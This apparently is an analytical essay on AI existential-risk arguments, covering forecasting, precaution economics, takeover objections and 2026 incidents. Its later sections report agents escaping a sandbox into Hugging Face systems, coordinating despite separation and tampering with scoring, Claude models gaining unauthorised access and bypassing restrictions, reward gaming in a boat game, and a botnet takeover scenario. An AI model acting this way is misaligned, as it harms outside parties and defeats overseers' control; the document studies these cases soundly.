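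A forecaster can also work from a model. Astronomers use records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often big ones happen, and they use physics to work out roughly how big an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. But AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and nobody has a trustworthy model of either.

Estimates of such risks have to rely on personal judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

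A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their forecasts of rare disasters can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events, and so greatly overstates the risk of rare disasters. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the accurate one to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for a better Brier score. If both answer the same questions, luck on ordinary events cancels out and the number for the logarithmic score falls to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still more than any forecaster has answered.

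Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. Some scoring rules also give an unlimited penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, which makes it safer to guess high. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development because of these estimates, and should choose policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

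They make a convincing case that nobody should treat "3%" as a measurement, but it is harder to say what follows from that. One reader pointed out that the same ignorance undermines their own claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, because if nobody knows the probability, we can't assume it is low.

People also often have to make decisions using poor probability estimates. Price (2024) recalls in *Big bang, low bar* that before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Neither figure came from large trials. The Shuttle flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough estimate was far more useful than no estimate. But the engineers had tested the relevant parts, so their guesses deserve more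 trust than anyone's guess about superintelligence.

Part of the trouble may be that a single probability doesn't show how much is unknown. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting three numbers that add up to 1: how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, how strongly it supports there being none, and how much is unknown. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, the evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the unknown part is 3/6. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, since one of the three sides seen has a star.

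Lohn applies this to a study in which people worried about AI gave a 25% chance of catastrophe and sceptics gave 0.1%. The 25% could stand for the three numbers 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which describe someone who thinks they know the odds. It could also stand for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because 0.001 is a quarter of the known part, 0.004. That person has hardly any evidence either way and can't rule catastrophe out. Both people would tell a minister "25%", though the minister ought to treat their answers very differently.

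### Paying a little to avoid a lot

A decision often doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of losing 10,000 units. If $p$ is the risk, $L$ the loss, $c$ the cost and $r$ the fraction of the risk that the measure removes, it is worth buying when $rpL > c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{rL} = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 10{,}000} = 0.0002$$

The measure pays for itself if the risk is above 0.02%, so deciding whether to buy it only requires knowing whether the risk exceeds that threshold. In Lohn's example, the sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the worried group puts it at 25%. The sceptics would expect to save 5 units for every unit spent and the worried group 1,250, so both should buy the measure even though their estimates differ by a factor of 250.

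That is a strong argument for cheap precautions that are likely to work. It gets weaker quickly once the assumptions are less kind:

| What changes | Risk needed to justify the measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02% |
| The measure has a 40% chance of raising the risk by half instead of halving it | 0.1% |
| It also causes 50 units of damage elsewhere, such as delayed medicines | 1.02% |
| It halves this risk but adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a different 10,000-unit loss | 0.22% |

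Each later row changes only one thing from the first. If the measure were as likely to backfire as to work, no level of risk would justify it. With 50 units of side costs, the median superforecaster in the tournament, who put the risk at 0.38%, would reject the measure, while the median AI expert, who put it at 3%, would accept it. So their disagreement matters when the side costs are high but hardly at all when they are low.

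The rival risk in the last row is also plausible. Amodei worries that authoritarian powers will build advanced AI if democracies don't. Someone who gives weight to the danger from AI because of a plausible story has to give weight to this danger too, since the evidence is similar.

The calculation has a better-known weakness, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. However small a chance you give the promise, the stranger can name a fortune so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. In the same way, raising the loss in the example from 10,000 units to 10 billion lowers the break-even probability to one in five billion. Narayanan and Kapoor object that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, because it prevents all future lives, it will outweigh everything else however unlikely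 it is.

Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are much larger than that. He thinks the more harm a danger could do, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk to accept from an AI that could end the species. This answers people who accept the estimates but does little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the estimates are guesses, since a guess of 3% isn't better evidence than a guess of 0.0003%.

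A better reply is to ask what makes the danger more likely than its opposite. The stranger is about as likely to reward you for keeping your wallet as for handing it over, so the two possibilities cancel out. A speculative risk is worth spending money on when there is some evidence that a precaution is more likely to prevent the disaster than to cause it. That is much easier to show for testing models before release than for a worldwide ban. This argument also doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future lives, because the people alive now are enough to justify a cheap precaution against a risk of a fraction of a per cent.

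### "It would find a way"

People who point out an obstacle to AI takeover tend to be told that the AI would find a way around it, whatever the obstacle is. They are told, for example, that if several officers have to approve a missile launch, the AI would trick them all, and that if it needs people to run its power stations, it would solve that problem in some way we aren't clever enough to foresee. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable" and complains that these leaders assume people would be powerless to intervene.

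Even careful writers find it hard to avoid arguing from the definition of superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) assesses the argument that humanity would have several chances to prevent a disaster. People could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of its energy and chips, stop short of a fully automated economy, deny it weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the chances remaining once it exists would help much. They start from Bostrom's definition, which covers planning and persuasion, and infer that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help. They give examples, such as making money on financial markets, but most of their case rests on the definition, which can't establish how much a superintelligence could achieve with those skills.

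The appeal to unforeseen methods has some value, but in the chess analogy it rests on the champion's record. The AI has no such record, so a sceptic can equally argue that eight billion people would find some unforeseen way to stop it.

Used without limit, the reply also throws away the evidence for its own side. Bayes' rule shows why. If $H$ is the claim that a superintelligence would win and $E$ is some observation,

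$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

An observation that is three times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false triples the odds on that hypothesis. Suppose someone argues that good behaviour in a test leaves the odds that an AI is dangerous unchanged, because a dangerous AI would hide its intentions. Then good behaviour must be equally likely whether or not the AI is dangerous, and so must bad behaviour, which therefore can't raise the odds. Anyone who counts failures as evidence of danger must also count successes as some evidence of safety.

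The objection therefore holds for some people who make the argument, but not for every version of it. Proponents can make narrower claims that could turn out false. For example, they might predict that each new generation of models will get past the same safeguards more often than the last, which AI companies can test. RAND researchers took a similar approach in their search for an extinction scenario, starting with a hypothesis and trying to disprove it.

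Sceptics can also be specific. Sharp points out that launching nuclear weapons requires several people's approval, and that most large companies and financial institutions keep backups disconnected from any network, so an attacker couldn't easily wipe out their records. Each barrier covers only one route, but anyone who thinks an AI would get past all of them should admit that each one makes success less likely, even if no one can say by how much.

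### Does it distract from present harms?

The 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argues that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from biased software, misinformation and the loss of privacy. It adds that this distraction benefits AI companies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing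 various harms and, in the later studies, how likely and how serious those harms would be.

The alarming headlines did alarm people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen compared with the control group:

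| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | not measured this way | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen | 1–10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so a few were bound to look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42, which fits the distraction hypothesis, was borderline and did not reappear in the third and largest study. Participants in that study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

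These are good experiments on a narrow question. They measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, whereas the critics mostly worry about what legislators, journalists and funders do over years.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for that wider claim. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which also made more people worry about extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They concede that there could be some trade-offs, since money spent on removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a takeover. One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they have a stake in the conclusion, although the bills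 are easy to check.

The philosopher Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, worries instead that calling a machine "superhuman" because it solves problems faster belittles people, since the machine has no empathy, consciousness or moral understanding. She agrees that unreliable AI in weapons and power grids is dangerous, but says we can argue for controlling it without the word "superhuman". She is right about that, and campaigners might do well to drop the word. But the danger would be no smaller, because an AI wouldn't need empathy to win a conflict.

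Even if talk of takeover did crowd out other problems, that would be a reason to talk about it less or differently, but it wouldn't be evidence that a takeover couldn't happen. Price also doubts that anyone has to choose between the two concerns, because rules made for today's AI will constrain what people can do about future AI.

### From a burning boat to a break-in

The objection that there is no evidence for such scenarios used to be much stronger. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) looked for evidence that AI systems would develop the wrong goals and seek power to achieve them. There was plenty of evidence for one part of this claim, "specification gaming", in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. For example, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the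 course. The program learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

None of Hadshar's examples of this was catastrophic. The few cases of a system learning a goal that only looked right during training were open to dispute. There were no public examples of an AI seeking power against its developers' wishes. Hadshar called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk and no sceptics, yet several of the six said the behaviour of AI systems so far was only a small part of why they worried.

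Much more dramatic evidence came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts the disclosure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account, based on an investigation by two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had worked together on things that none could have done alone.

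OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some risked their own test scores on experiments that might help the group. They also tried to interfere with the scoring. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to find out the most they could do, and nothing catastrophic happened.

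Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case and reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the test to the real internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged their impact minimal.

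### What the incidents are evidence for

The Hugging Face incident mainly supports premise 4, that a system's aims could conflict with people's. The agents pursued a goal their developers hadn't wanted, and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The incident also gives some support to premise 2, because the agents used their skill at computing to get past real defences. And it shows that large numbers of copies can coordinate, which a takeover would require.

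The four Claude incidents are weaker evidence of aims, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may not think it is harming anyone. They are better evidence of ability, and of how easily an ordinary mistake can make human safeguards fail. The October cases are weak evidence for premise 4 and almost none for premises 2 and 3, because submitting a form doesn't involve competing with anyone.

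None of them is much evidence about premise 3, because breaking a rule is very different from defeating the people who made it once they are determined to stop you. A teenager who breaks into a company's computers has shown real skill, but not that he could hold off the police. OpenAI's agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned, and investigators could afterwards go through what the agents had written. No government was trying to shut the agents down.

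Newport blames the incident on OpenAI's negligence and doesn't see it as a sign of AI slipping out of control. He compares the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would win a navigation challenge. OpenAI's choices clearly mattered. But almost any accident with a machine involves some human failing, as Swoboda and colleagues point out about a similar argument. Blaming negligence therefore doesn't make the machine safe, and the incident is worrying if safety depends on no AI company ever being careless.

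### Amodei asks for a slowdown

In *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) reported on 12 September that Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. Amodei's two reasons were the faster pace of progress and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting "botnet", a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

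Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that with today's models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a follow-up essay that turns the plan into principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

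Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning the race. Banks put up with resident supervisors because the law makes them, whereas evaluators a company invites in may end up wanting jobs there. This is a good objection to letting AI companies regulate themselves, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, Karpf's argument is a reason for stricter rules.

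Sharp questions the danger. He says the Hugging Face break-in did very little damage, and recalls that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release. That false alarm is a fair reason to discount Amodei's judgement somewhat, but it is a poor guide to what today's systems can do, because they are so much more capable than GPT-2.

Amodei's warning also describes something well short of a takeover. A botnet that controlled the internet would give an AI computing power, access to many machines and a way to survive deletion attempts. But people would still have the power stations, the armies and every machine that isn't online, and they would have a very good reason to cooperate. The warning does have the merit of giving a date, since his 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027. Evaluators could also test it before any disaster by putting a swarm of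 the newest agents on a closed network and seeing how long it lasts while a team of defenders tries to remove it.
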